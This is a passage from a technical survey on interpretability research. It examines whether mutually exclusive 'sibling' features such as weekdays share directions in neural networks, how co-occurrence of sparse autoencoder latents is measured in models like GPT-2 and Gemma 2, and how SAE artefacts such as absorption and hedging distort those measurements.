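- When evidence rose and fell in a cycle through all the classes, so that neighbours were often active together, nearly every run gave the same circular order.

Small input changes chosen to make one network give the wrong answer also worked on another network from the same condition in 5% of cases with independent evidence, 33% with paired evidence and 98% with cyclic evidence. Such changes exploit the particular overlaps between directions, so they transfer only if both networks have similar overlaps.

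According to Stevinson and colleagues, the arrangements keep features that are often active together from interfering. This seems at odds with constructive interference, where such features benefit from overlapping. The difference is probably due partly to the task. Their networks have to identify the strongest of several active classes, which is harder when evidence for one class also counts as evidence for another. The word networks only have to identify which words are present, and "December" is good evidence for "Christmas". Whether co-occurring siblings should overlap therefore depends on whether later layers need to compare them or only detect them.

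A shared subspace can also have causes unrelated to co-occurrence. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where concepts such as marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where concepts share dimensions because their relationships matter. It counts the days of the week as structural. But exclusivity alone can be enough, since Huang and Hahn's features have no meaning and no other relationships, and each group still got its own subspace. By contrast, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair appearing only once so that no two numbers were correlated. The numbers still formed circles, because the network computed with their sines and cosines. The plane that weekdays share in a language model could therefore come from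 their exclusivity or from the way the model computes with them.

### Breaking exclusivity by degrees

The most direct experiment would be to train a network on groups of exclusive features, then let features from the same group occur together at a controlled, rising rate. No published work seems to have done this. Elhage and colleagues tested violation rates of 0 and 100%. Huang and Hahn varied how often different groups occurred together, but never let two features from the same group do so. The generator for the 12 synthetic months has a suitable setting, which ranges from nearly one month per input to a broad mixture of neighbouring months, but Prieto and colleagues report no results from varying it.

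The closest experiment is a test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE whose latents can be negative, so that a single latent can represent both members of an opposite pair. In one test they generated data from eight opposite pairs in a plane, with one pair active on each input. They varied the correlation within pairs from −1, where exactly one member is active, to 0, where the two are independent, and performance declined gradually. However, the directions were fixed as opposites, so the test measured how well a decoder performs when exclusivity breaks down and could not show whether a network would have stopped representing the pairs as opposites.

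For a fixed arrangement, the formulas predict a gradual decline, since the error of an opposite pair grows in proportion to the violation rate. The arrangement may change more abruptly. Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon increasingly rare and found that the shape first stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon was replaced by two opposite pairs, and the fifth feature was dropped. Siblings that co-occur increasingly often might likewise keep their exclusive arrangement, with growing errors, until another arrangement becomes better. For a single pair in one dimension, this happens at a violation rate of one third. The rate could be much lower in a group of 20, where each feature can collide with 19 others.

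## Co-occurrence rates measured in language models

Experimenters set the violation rate in the small networks, and the best arrangement for siblings depended largely on it. In a language model, researchers have to estimate the rate from the activations, usually by counting how often sparse autoencoder latents fire together.

### Counting which latents fire together

Researchers run a large sample of text through the model, feed each token's activation vector at one layer to the SAE, and record which latents fire, meaning that they exceed a threshold. They then count the tokens on which each pair of latents fires together. If latents $i$ and $j$ fire on fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the tokens and were independent, they would fire together on a fraction $p_i p_j$, which is the baseline for the lift.

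The following counts are invented, for two latents on a million tokens:

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fires | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |
| A silent | 990 | 997,010 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If A and B fired independently, the expected number of joint firings would be 2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 2. They fire together 10 times, so the lift is 10/2 = 5. The violation rate is 10/2,000 = 0.5% for A and 10/1,000 = 1% for B.

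A third measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the tokens on which both latents fire by the tokens on which at least one does:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|} = \frac{10}{2{,}990} \approx 0.003$$

The Jaccard similarity of two latents is close to 1 only if they fire on nearly the same tokens. A latent that is active almost everywhere would look closely related to all the others in a ranking by raw co-occurrence counts, but Jaccard similarity prevents this. However, no single Jaccard value corresponds to independence. Two independent latents of frequency $p$ score about $p/2$, so rarer latents score lower even if they are still independent.

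The two features in the table have a high lift, meaning they co-occur much more often than chance would predict. But their low violation rates make them look nearly exclusive, and their low Jaccard similarity makes them look barely related.

The measured co-occurrence rate also depends on the threshold. If a second sibling feature is often present but weak, a high threshold excludes it from the count, even though it still interferes.

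### GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

*Compositionality and Ambiguity*, released by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom in December 2024, has the broadest published count. It mostly covers GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with activation vectors of 768 numbers. They used seven existing SAEs for one middle layer, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152 latents, and a sample of about two million tokens. They counted a latent as active when its value exceeded 1.5, a threshold they chose to reduce noise. They repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, but had to exclude special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, because so many latents fired together on them.

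In both models, co-occurrence rates were more spread out than independence predicts. Many pairs of latents fired together much less often than chance, and a minority did so more often. The average rate for a pair fell with every increase in width, and pairs above chance became less common.

Clarke and colleagues also linked latents by Jaccard similarity and deleted the weakest links until no connected cluster had more than 200 members. Most latents ended up with no links, and the remaining clusters were smaller and fewer in wider SAEs. Clarke and colleagues describe the unlinked latents as independent, which is too strong, because the pair in the table above would probably lose its link too, despite co-occurring five times as often as expected by chance.

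Much of the fall in co-occurrence rates with width comes from the growing number of possible pairs. In the wider GPT-2 SAEs, about 30 latents are active on a token, which makes about 435 active pairs however many latents the SAE has, while the number of possible pairs grows from about 295,000 at a width of 768 to 1.2 billion at 49,152. The average rate per pair therefore has to drop steeply, even if the latents are no more independent than before.

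The decline in pairs that co-occur more often than chance is more informative because this measure compares observed rates with expected ones. It suggests that broad latents in a narrow SAE co-occur partly because each covers several finer features. Another possible explanation is absorption, an error in which a latent fails to activate on some examples of its own concept. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that absorption gets worse as SAEs widen.

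Sample size also limits what the widest SAEs can show. At a width of 49,152, an average latent fires on about 0.06% of tokens. Two independent latents of that frequency should fire together less than once in two million tokens, so finding no co-occurrence is poor evidence that they fire together less often than chance predicts.

### What the spread says about siblings

Clarke and colleagues did not sort the pairs by meaning, so their totals mix siblings with unrelated latents. Topics alone can produce a wide spread of lifts, even if none of the latents are siblings. Suppose that half of a corpus is computer code and half is prose, and that two latents each fire on 2% of code tokens, independently of each other, and never in prose. Each then fires on 1% of all tokens. Independence over the whole corpus predicts that they co-occur on 0.01% of tokens, but they co-occur on 0.02%, a lift of 2.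 A latent that fires only in code and one that fires only in prose never co-occur, so their lift is 0.

The results therefore show that many pairs of features rarely occur together, but not that this is more true of siblings than of other pairs. The reason two features rarely co-occur doesn't affect how much they interfere. A feature for Python code and a feature for romance novels can share an axis with as little interference as Monday and Tuesday if they co-occur as rarely. If such pairs are common, a network has many pairs it can overlap with little interference, and only some of them are siblings.

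One of the clusters does consist of labelled siblings. In the earliest layer of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found eight linked latents for the days of the week. Seven of them each fire on one day's name. The eighth, a hub, fires with the day's own latent when the name has no space in front of it. The strong links therefore run between each day and the hub, not between days. This is consistent with exclusivity on a single token, but that is expected in the earliest layer, where the vector mostly reflects the token itself.

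The hub also shows how labels can mislead. On its own, it looks like a second latent for Tuesday because Tuesdays activate it most. A count based on this label would record Tuesday as active on many "Friday" tokens. The months form a similar cluster with its own hub, but the latent for May is not connected to it.

Other clusters do link alternatives, such as different uses of "how" or the quantities "some of" and "all of". The aggregate figures don't show how common such clusters are among all sets of siblings.

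### Co-occurrence and direction

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that latents with similar directions tend to occur together in Gemma 2 2B. If exclusivity were the main reason for overlapping directions, these latents should tend not to occur together. The researchers took an SAE with about 16,000 latents from a middle layer, ran 50,000 documents through the model, and grouped the latents by co-occurrence without using their directions. A classifier could then predict a latent's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than chance. Groups formed from the directions also matched those formed from co-occurrence 954 standard deviations better than chance.

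However, Li and colleagues counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A latent that fires on a random 0.1% of tokens will fire in about 23% of such blocks. Two independent latents of this kind would both fire in about one block in 20, but on only one token in a million. Sibling latents can therefore have similar directions and fire in many of the same blocks without ever firing on the same token.

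The groups are also much broader than a set of siblings. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

The standard deviations measure how unlikely the match is to be chance, not how closely direction follows co-occurrence. In DINO, a vision model, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.28 between how often concepts are active together and how similar their directions are, so one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. This result comes from images rather than text, but it illustrates that a relationship can be weak even when it is clearly not due to chance. Where direction does follow co-occurrence, the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found in their word networks may explain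 why.

### Indirect signs of exclusive groups

Huang and Hahn looked for exclusive groups in language models without using latents. If an exclusive group has its own subspace, activations projected onto that subspace lie along a few lines, one per feature, and each activation has a close neighbour. A wrong division mixes features from different groups in one subspace, and their many combinations fill it more evenly, so neighbours are farther apart. The method therefore rotates and divides the activation space to make nearest neighbours within each subspace as close as possible, and it merges subspaces that still carry much information about each other.

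On synthetic data with known groups, the method nearly recovered the true subspaces. Huang and Hahn also tested it on GPT-2 Small, using five pieces of information whose role in the model was known from earlier research, such as which token came before the current one. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different input and measured how concentrated the effect on the output was in a few subspaces. On their scale, 0 means the effect is evenly spread, values near 1 mean that one subspace has nearly all of it, and anything above 0.6 is satisfactory. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for a random rotation.

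Scores for some variables differ from the average. For the name of a sentence's subject, one of the variables that Huang and Hahn expect to be exclusive, the raw score was only 0.50, while the SAE clusters reached 0.74.

In one layer of GPT-2 Small, separate subspaces held the current token, the preceding token, the position in the text and the topic. The first three each have exactly one value at any point, so their values are always mutually exclusive, but a passage can have two topics.

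The method also found meaningful subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that contained a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which prize he had won. Some subspaces mainly affected whether the model recalled the true answer, and others whether it copied the false one.

These findings fit a model organised into variables that take one value at a time, but they don't measure how strictly the variables do so. Huang and Hahn point out that their method can also be justified without assuming exclusive groups, because it makes the subspaces as independent of one another as possible. Two subspaces can be independent even if features inside each often co-occur. The smallest subspaces in their search also had 32 dimensions, which is far too large to isolate the plane that represents the weekdays.

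Opposite pairs, the simplest arrangement from the toy networks, appear among the latents of real SAEs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. Each latent was scored by how close any other latent comes to being its opposite, in both the direction that detects it and the direction it adds back. A perfect opposite scores 1. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and with another type of SAE.

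These pairs come at least partly from the model's activations, not just from SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Exclusivity would be valuable for latents that fire this often, since two independent latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would fire together on 9% of them.

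The exclusivity of a pair may still come from the SAE rather than from the text. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, such as position relative to a midpoint. If the two latents' detecting directions are exact opposites, both can fire on the same token only if their biases are large enough to activate them without much input. An opposite pair could therefore be a single signed feature that the SAE has split into two latents.

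Some pairs in the middle layers look more like alternatives, because the active member often switches when the main topic or entity changes. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards one member or the other and had another language model judge which member's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same context, but in 53–80% when they came from elsewhere. So these pairs may indicate which of two local topics is current, but unlike Monday and Tuesday, their members have no fixed meanings.

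### Labelled siblings in larger models

Clarke and colleagues' counts are early measurements on small models, and later work has improved on them in some respects. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts such as days, ages and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. They fitted an Ising model to data on which latents were on or off. The Ising model gives each latent a tendency to fire and each pair a coupling, which is negative if the two latents exclude each other. Fitting all the couplings together helps with the problem of topics, because the model can attribute an association between two latents to a third that accompanies both.

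On synthetic data, the couplings recovered the groups built into the data. In the language model, they helped find structures that Bhalla and colleagues had already located using labelled examples, as well as some new ones. When each latent covers one part of a circle or curve, the couplings within the group are negative, as exclusivity predicts. But the SAEs often used a mixture of narrow and broad latents, with several redundant ones active at once, so two active latents in a group could both represent the same day. A negative coupling also shows only that two latents tend not to be active together, and doesn't give the violation rate, which is the share of occurrences where they are.

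Gupta and colleagues provide the closest thing to a direct test for weekdays on the same model. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday name. The activations at that last token formed seven clusters, one per day, with the space between them almost empty. If a neighbouring day were often active at similar strength, many activations should lie between the clusters.

A weak second day would be harder to detect. The directions for Monday and Tuesday are about 51° apart, so adding Tuesday at 10% of Monday's strength turns the vector by only about 4°. In template sentences, mentioning a time of day turned the vector by up to 6.3°, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" turned it by similar amounts. Rotations this small therefore do not show that a second day is present.

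Other studies have labelled siblings but measure something else:

- Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, identified groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B for ten countries. Suppressing one country's group and amplifying another's usually changed the answer accordingly, but the test always replaced one sibling with the other. Latents were also hard to choose by label, since no automatic description in the groups found for Spain mentioned Spain.
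- Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, took families such as fruits from a lexical database and examined their directions in Pythia-160m. To see what happens when several siblings are active, they added up stored activations for one to four of them. This tests the response to a co-occurrence but says nothing about how often one arises in text.
- Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models and checked whether they recover families of places and species. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, so siblings can easily meet in it. In the authors' own example, a headline about a tennis final, the features for both players should be present.

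No published study seems to report the violation rate for a labelled set of siblings on ordinary text. The first step in measuring it would be to find a rule for choosing latents by their behaviour instead of their descriptions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives such a rule for the months of the year, accepting a latent if it fires on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of background tokens.

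The count would then need much more text than the early studies used. If a latent for Monday fires on one token in 10,000, a sample of two million tokens contains 200 firings, and a violation rate of 1% would produce two violations. Collecting 100 violations would take about 100 million tokens. This is feasible, since Sun and colleagues used a sample of that size to measure how often individual latents fire in some of their SAEs.

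## How sparse autoencoders distort co-occurrence rates

Every count in the previous section relies on a latent's firing as a sign that a feature is present. But latents miss some occurrences and fire on some tokens where the feature is absent, and these errors can depend on which other features are active. To measure the errors, researchers generate synthetic activations from features they have chosen, train SAEs on those activations, and compare the latents with the chosen features.

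The two kinds of error have very different effects on a violation rate. Let $r$ be the share of true co-occurrences of A and B on which B's latent fires, and $e$ the share of A's other occurrences on which it fires falsely. If A itself is identified correctly, the measured violation rate is

$$m = r\,v + e\,(1 - v)$$

If the true rate $v$ is 1%, missing half of the co-occurrences lowers the measured rate to 0.5%. If B's latent instead detects every co-occurrence but also fires falsely on 2% of A's other occurrences, the measured rate rises to about 3%. This triples the rate even though the latent correctly indicates whether B is present on 98% of A's tokens.

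### One latent in place of two

An SAE limits the number of active latents with a penalty or a fixed cap, so when two features often occur together, representing the pair with one latent incurs less of the penalty, or uses less of the cap, than using two. The blog post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examined this early on, and a later post, *Broken Latents*, gives a clear example. It uses four independent features at right angles, each present on 20% of inputs, and an SAE with eight latents. Ideally, four latents would match the features and four would never fire. Instead, one latent represented features 0 and 1 together, and the separate latents for those features did not fire when it did.

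If both features have strength 1, the values of two separate latents add up to 2, while one latent pointing midway between them needs a value of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The single latent therefore lowers the penalty on the sum of the values by 29%, with no loss of accuracy. The two features co-occur with a violation rate of 20% and a lift of 1, but their separate latents never fire together. An SAE that used the same weights for encoding and decoding learned all four features correctly.

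A combination needs to be fairly common to have its own latent. If the Monday feature fires on one token in 1,000 and the Tuesday feature fires with it 1% of the time, the two fire together on one token in 100,000, so only a very wide SAE is likely to have a latent for the pair. A common combination such as "black and white" is more likely to have one, so this error mainly hides the pairs that co-occur most.

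Siblings can also lose their separate latents because their directions have a part in common. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues write each sibling's direction as $v + \alpha r_i$. Here $v$ is a parent direction that all the siblings share, $r_i$ is specific to one sibling, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the specific part. Let each active latent cost $\lambda$. With $k$ siblings active, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and rebuild the activation exactly. A single latent for the parent costs $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when

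$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two active siblings and $1.33\alpha^2$ for four, so a single parent latent replaces the siblings sooner when more of them are active. When only one sibling is active, the parent latent never replaces it. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ latents with the largest values, switched as predicted in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. In the other four, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the specific parts.

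The formula compares an SAE that has only the parent with one that has only the siblings. If the siblings' latents are available, one of them can represent two active siblings with less error than the parent can. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the parent alone leaves an error of 0.5, but one sibling's latent at 1.8 times its normal strength leaves 0.45. A count would then record one unusually strong sibling and no violation.

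### Absorption

The best-known distortion affects a general feature and a more specific one, such as "animal" and "dog". The specific feature, the child, occurs only where the general one, its parent, is also present. In another experiment from *Broken Latents*, again with four features and this time four latents, feature 1 is the child of feature 0. The trained SAE ended up with the following latents for them:

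| Latent | Fires when | Adds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
| Child's | feature 1 is present | features 0 and 1 |

In absorption, the child feature's latent also encodes the parent's direction, so the parent's latent doesn't fire when the child is present. The SAE therefore uses one fewer active latent on every input that contains the child. The parent feature is present whenever the child is, but their latents never fire together, so counting how often they do would make the two features look perfectly exclusive.

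Absorption also occurs when the child sometimes appears without the parent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested a case where the parent was present in 95% of the child's occurrences. When both were present, the parent's latent still fired, but noticeably more weakly than when the parent appeared alone. A co-occurrence count with a high activation threshold could therefore miss the parent.

Absorption should affect true siblings much less. It lets the autoencoder activate one fewer latent with little error only because the child feature rarely appears without its parent, whereas Monday nearly always appears without Tuesday. If Monday's latent also added Tuesday's direction, it would be wrong on almost every Monday. The greater risk is choosing the wrong pairs. A general month latent that doesn't activate on "April" would look like a sibling of April's latent, and including it would make the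 group seem more exclusive than it is.

The training objective alone can produce these patterns. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives both absorption and dense opposite pairs from the conditions that an optimal set of latents must meet. The second result is another reason for caution about the pairs that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B.

### Hedging

In hedging, a latent mixes in part of another, correlated feature. Unlike absorption, hedging gets worse as the SAE becomes narrower, because it comes from training the SAE to reconstruct activations accurately with too few latents.

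The case closest to siblings in *Feature Hedging* has two features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 is present on 10% of the inputs that contain feature 1 and on 20% of the rest, so their lift is about 0.57. The latent learned feature 1 with a negative amount of feature 2 mixed in, so its value is lower when both are present. Ideally, it would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. With two latents, the SAE learned both features perfectly.

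When two features tend to occur together, the autoencoder mixes them with a positive sign. A latent for feature 1 that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 occurs alone, which the sparsity penalty discourages. When the correlation was positive but weak, a strong enough penalty removed the mixture. The penalty did not help when the correlation was negative, because a negative amount of feature 2 never makes the latent fire more often. Raising the penalty can therefore remove false co-occurrences while leaving the error that makes features look more exclusive than they are.

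In the one-latent experiment, feature 2 had no latent of its own, so there was no pair of latents to count. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found the same mixing in SAEs that had a latent for every feature but too low an L0, the average number of latents active per input. The experiment used five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The SAE started from the correct solution but was allowed an L0 of only 1.8. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the other four features, each of their latents gained a negative component of feature 0.

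An SAE can reconstruct its inputs accurately without learning the correct features. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the SAE's L0 to 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions, so minimizing the error led training away from those directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three types of SAE on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features.

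It is less clear how much hedging matters for rare siblings. The two features in the one-latent experiment have a correlation of about −0.11. Two perfectly exclusive features have a correlation of only −0.01 if each is present on 1% of tokens, and −0.001 if each is present on 0.1%. The negative mixture between two weekdays should therefore be small, although a latent may contain many such mixtures from different features.

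Hedging occurs in real SAEs. *Feature Hedging* measured it in Gemma 2 2B by adding latents to a trained SAE and checking whether the existing ones lost part of the new directions. The effect was largest at widths of 4,096 and below, but it persisted at 65,536. Hedging can also create above-chance pairs in narrow SAEs, another possible reason for the decline with width that Clarke and colleagues reported.

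### Thresholds, competition and cancellation

The threshold for counting a latent as active matters most when siblings' directions overlap. If Tuesday's latent simply took the inner product with Tuesday's direction, the 51° angle between neighbouring weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B would give it a value of 0.63 when only Monday was present at a strength of 1. A threshold of 0.6 would then count every such Monday as a Tuesday too, giving a violation rate of 100%. A threshold of 0.8 would remove these false violations, but it would also miss Tuesday when it was present alongside Monday at less than 17% of Monday's strength. A trained encoder may separate the days better, but raising its threshold to remove false violations would still risk missing real ones.

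The SAE's method of enforcing sparsity acts as another threshold. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the usual penalty on the sum of latent values shrinks all of them towards zero, while TopK sets the small ones to exactly zero. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the second effect rank interference, where a latent with a positive value is set to zero because others rank higher. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an extreme form, in which a weak latent that follows the same pattern as a stronger one never outranks it and so never fires.

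Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that TopK, which fixes the number of active latents, cannot use more for concepts that need more. This is a particular problem when a token carries more features than usual. A token late in a sentence about several people may well need more latents, and the second sibling could be among the features left out. The limit also lowers the average lift slightly, even if the choice of latents is random. With exactly 30 latents active on every token, the average pair has a lift of about 29/30, or 0.97. This reduction is too small to explain the strong avoidance that Clarke and colleagues observed.

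No SAE can detect the hidden errors described earlier, in which a co-occurrence produces the same activation as an ordinary input. For example, when two opposite siblings cancel, an accurate SAE activates neither latent. The measured violation rate can therefore be zero for the arrangements where co-occurrence does the most damage.

### Recovery when siblings are exclusive by construction

The small tests above isolate one error at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test that combines them, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. To generate an activation, the program:

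1. draws a set of features, with weak random correlations between them,
2. removes any child whose parent is absent,
3. keeps one sibling at random wherever several children of the same parent remain, and
4. adds up the directions of the surviving features, scaled by their strengths.

It also raises the initial probabilities to make up for the features that steps 2 and 3 remove. On average, 34 features are active.

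The SAEs had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, as is probably true of SAEs for language models. For each latent, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the feature with the closest direction and measured how well the latent's firing matched that feature's presence. They used the F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines precision, the share of firings that are correct, with recall, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. They are trained to reconstruct activations from small subsets of their latents as well as from the whole set. Supervised classifiers, trained with the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged 0.974. A higher L0 improved the SAEs' recall but reduced their precision.

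An F1 of 0.88 is good enough for finding examples of a feature but not for measuring a low violation rate. Suppose A, B and two other features are exclusive siblings, each present on 1% of tokens, and 12% of the firings of B's latent are false. If the false firings are spread evenly over the other three siblings, B's latent fires on 4% of A's occurrences, although the true violation rate is zero. If they fall on random tokens instead, it fires on about 0.1%. The first pattern is plausible for latents that include part of the parent's direction, which all four siblings share. SynthSAEBench could be used to test which pattern is closer to the truth, but its published scores are averages over latents and don't include how often siblings' latents fire together.

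The benchmark is also easier than a language model because its directions are random and pushed apart, so siblings are not packed into a shared plane or arranged as opposite pairs. Since siblings never co-occur in the data, the benchmark can test for false violations but not missed ones.

### Rising correlation between known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used activations from two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, on about 383,000 sentences generated from a grammar. They labelled each sentence for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, then gradually increased the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, in the training sentences. They kept the language model fixed, so any change in performance came from the SAE or classifier they trained on its activations.

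Supervised classifiers identified the concepts much better than SAEs did. The classifiers and one type of SAE stayed fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5, but most methods got worse above that. For two features that are each present on 1% of tokens, a correlation of 0.5 means a violation rate of about 50%, far higher than for nearly exclusive siblings. These results don't show that lower correlations are safe, however. *Sparse but Wrong* found mixing even at small correlations when L0 was too low. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), one training method stopped recovering features reliably once a measure of their co-occurrence reached $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

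A second result, which matters more for counting siblings, is that each concept was spread over many latents, even though most latents responded to only one concept. Classifiers needed at least ten latents before adding more brought little improvement. Choosing one latent for Monday and one for Tuesday would therefore miss co-occurrences that other latents pick up. Counting every pair in a group would instead overcount, because two latents that both stand for Monday would be counted as a violation whenever they fired together.

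Each sentence in Mueller and colleagues' study had exactly one sentiment and one domain, so two sentiments or two domains never occurred together. The correlations were between values of different variables. The study therefore shows what happens when unrelated concepts are correlated, not when exclusive ones start to co-occur.

### The direction of each bias

| Source of error | Pairs it affects most | Apparent exclusivity | Conditions that make it worse |
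| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One latent for a combination | features that often co-occur | too high | spare latents, strong sparsity penalty |
| One latent for several active siblings | siblings with a shared direction | too high | strong sparsity penalty |
| Absorption | parent and child | too high | wide SAE |
| Hedging, negative correlation | features that avoid each other | too high | narrow SAE or low L0 |
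| Hedging, positive correlation | features that attract each other | too low | narrow SAE or low L0 |
| High threshold or TopK limit | pairs with one weak member | too high | tokens with many active features |
| Low threshold or high L0 | features with overlapping directions | too low | tightly packed siblings |
| Several latents for one concept | any | too high if the count uses one latent per concept, too low if it treats duplicates as siblings | wide SAE |
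| Cancellation in the model | siblings in opposite directions | too high | similar strengths |

Most of these errors make features look more exclusive than they are. The high threshold and the about 30 active latents in Clarke and colleagues' GPT-2 counts both have this effect, so those counts probably understate co-occurrence. We can't safely conclude the same about a pair of siblings with a measured rate of 1 or 2%, because a few false firings can outweigh all the missed ones.

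### Checks that would help

Supervised classifiers are the obvious first check for siblings that have names, because labels are easy to obtain. A classifier that has to choose one of seven days can never output two. Using seven separate classifiers avoids this problem, but if Monday's is trained with Tuesdays as negative examples, it may learn to count evidence for Tuesday against Monday and so miss the co-occurrences it was meant to find. The training set should include tokens where both days are present, or at least negative examples without any weekday.

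Another check is to repeat the count with SAEs of several widths and L0 values. Peng and colleagues predict that genuine features persist as SAEs grow, and that large enough SAEs recover both parent and child. A violation rate that changes greatly with width is therefore suspect, even if the parent's direction is stable, because absorption can change when the parent's latent fires without changing its direction. *Sparse but Wrong* tests L0 without labels by measuring the average overlap between the SAE's directions, which rises when L0 is too low. In Gemma 2 2B, this test and performance on labelled tasks both pointed to about 200 active latents, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100. General quality scores are less useful for choosing an SAE. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that even the most reliable benchmark was poor at distinguishing variants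 of the same type of SAE.

Planted co-occurrences would measure the errors directly. Researchers could add Tuesday's direction to activations from Monday tokens at a known strength and record how often Tuesday's latent fires. This gives $r$, and the untouched Monday tokens give $e$, provided that they contain no trace of Tuesday. The true rate then follows from the measured one:

$$v = \frac{m - e}{r - e}$$

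If the measured rate is 3%, with $r = 0.7$ and $e = 0.02$, the true rate is about 1.5%. Estimates of how much capacity exclusivity saves should use this corrected rate.

Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they added stored activations together. The activation along the family's shared direction rose steadily with the number of siblings, but they didn't report whether each sibling's own latent kept firing. Adding activations also assumes that the model combines siblings by addition, which Gupta and colleagues' results on two-day sentences contradict for weekdays. Some of the planted cases should therefore be real sentences in which both siblings apply. In synthetic data, SynthSAEBench lets users change the rules for siblings, so they could set the co-occurrence rate to 1%, 5% or 20% and compare it with how often the siblings' latents fire together.

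## Ambiguous words and mixed categories

Some tokens fit two siblings at once. "How" can open a question or introduce a degree, "most of" lies between "some of" and "all of", and a French noun in a Spanish sentence is French in form but Spanish in context. No study of such tokens seems to report a violation rate, but several show that a second active sibling may distort the readout of the first or carry information that the model needs.

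### Unclear uses of "how"

In a middle layer of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fire on the word "how". One responds to questions ("how did you guys meet?") and another to degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Two more fire together when it describes the manner of doing something. When the meaning is unclear, as in "how I train you", the question and degree latents are both partly active, and the cluster's other latents fire weakly. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this split activity represents uncertainty about the meaning.

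There is a good reason for a language model to keep such a record. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector at "how" cannot depend on the words that follow, and yet it has to predict the next one. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, point out that the most accurate prediction is an average over all possible readings $s$ of the text so far, weighted by their probabilities:

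$$P(\text{next word}) = \sum_s P(\text{next word} \mid s)\,P(s)$$

Suppose the degree reading has a probability of 90% and the question reading 10%, and "did" comes next in 20% of questions but only 0.02% of the other cases. Averaging over the two readings gives "did" a probability of about 2%. A model that dropped the question reading would give it 0.02%, a hundred times less. Even an unlikely second reading is worth keeping, because dropping it improves the prediction by a factor of only 1/0.9 when the likelier reading turns out to be right.

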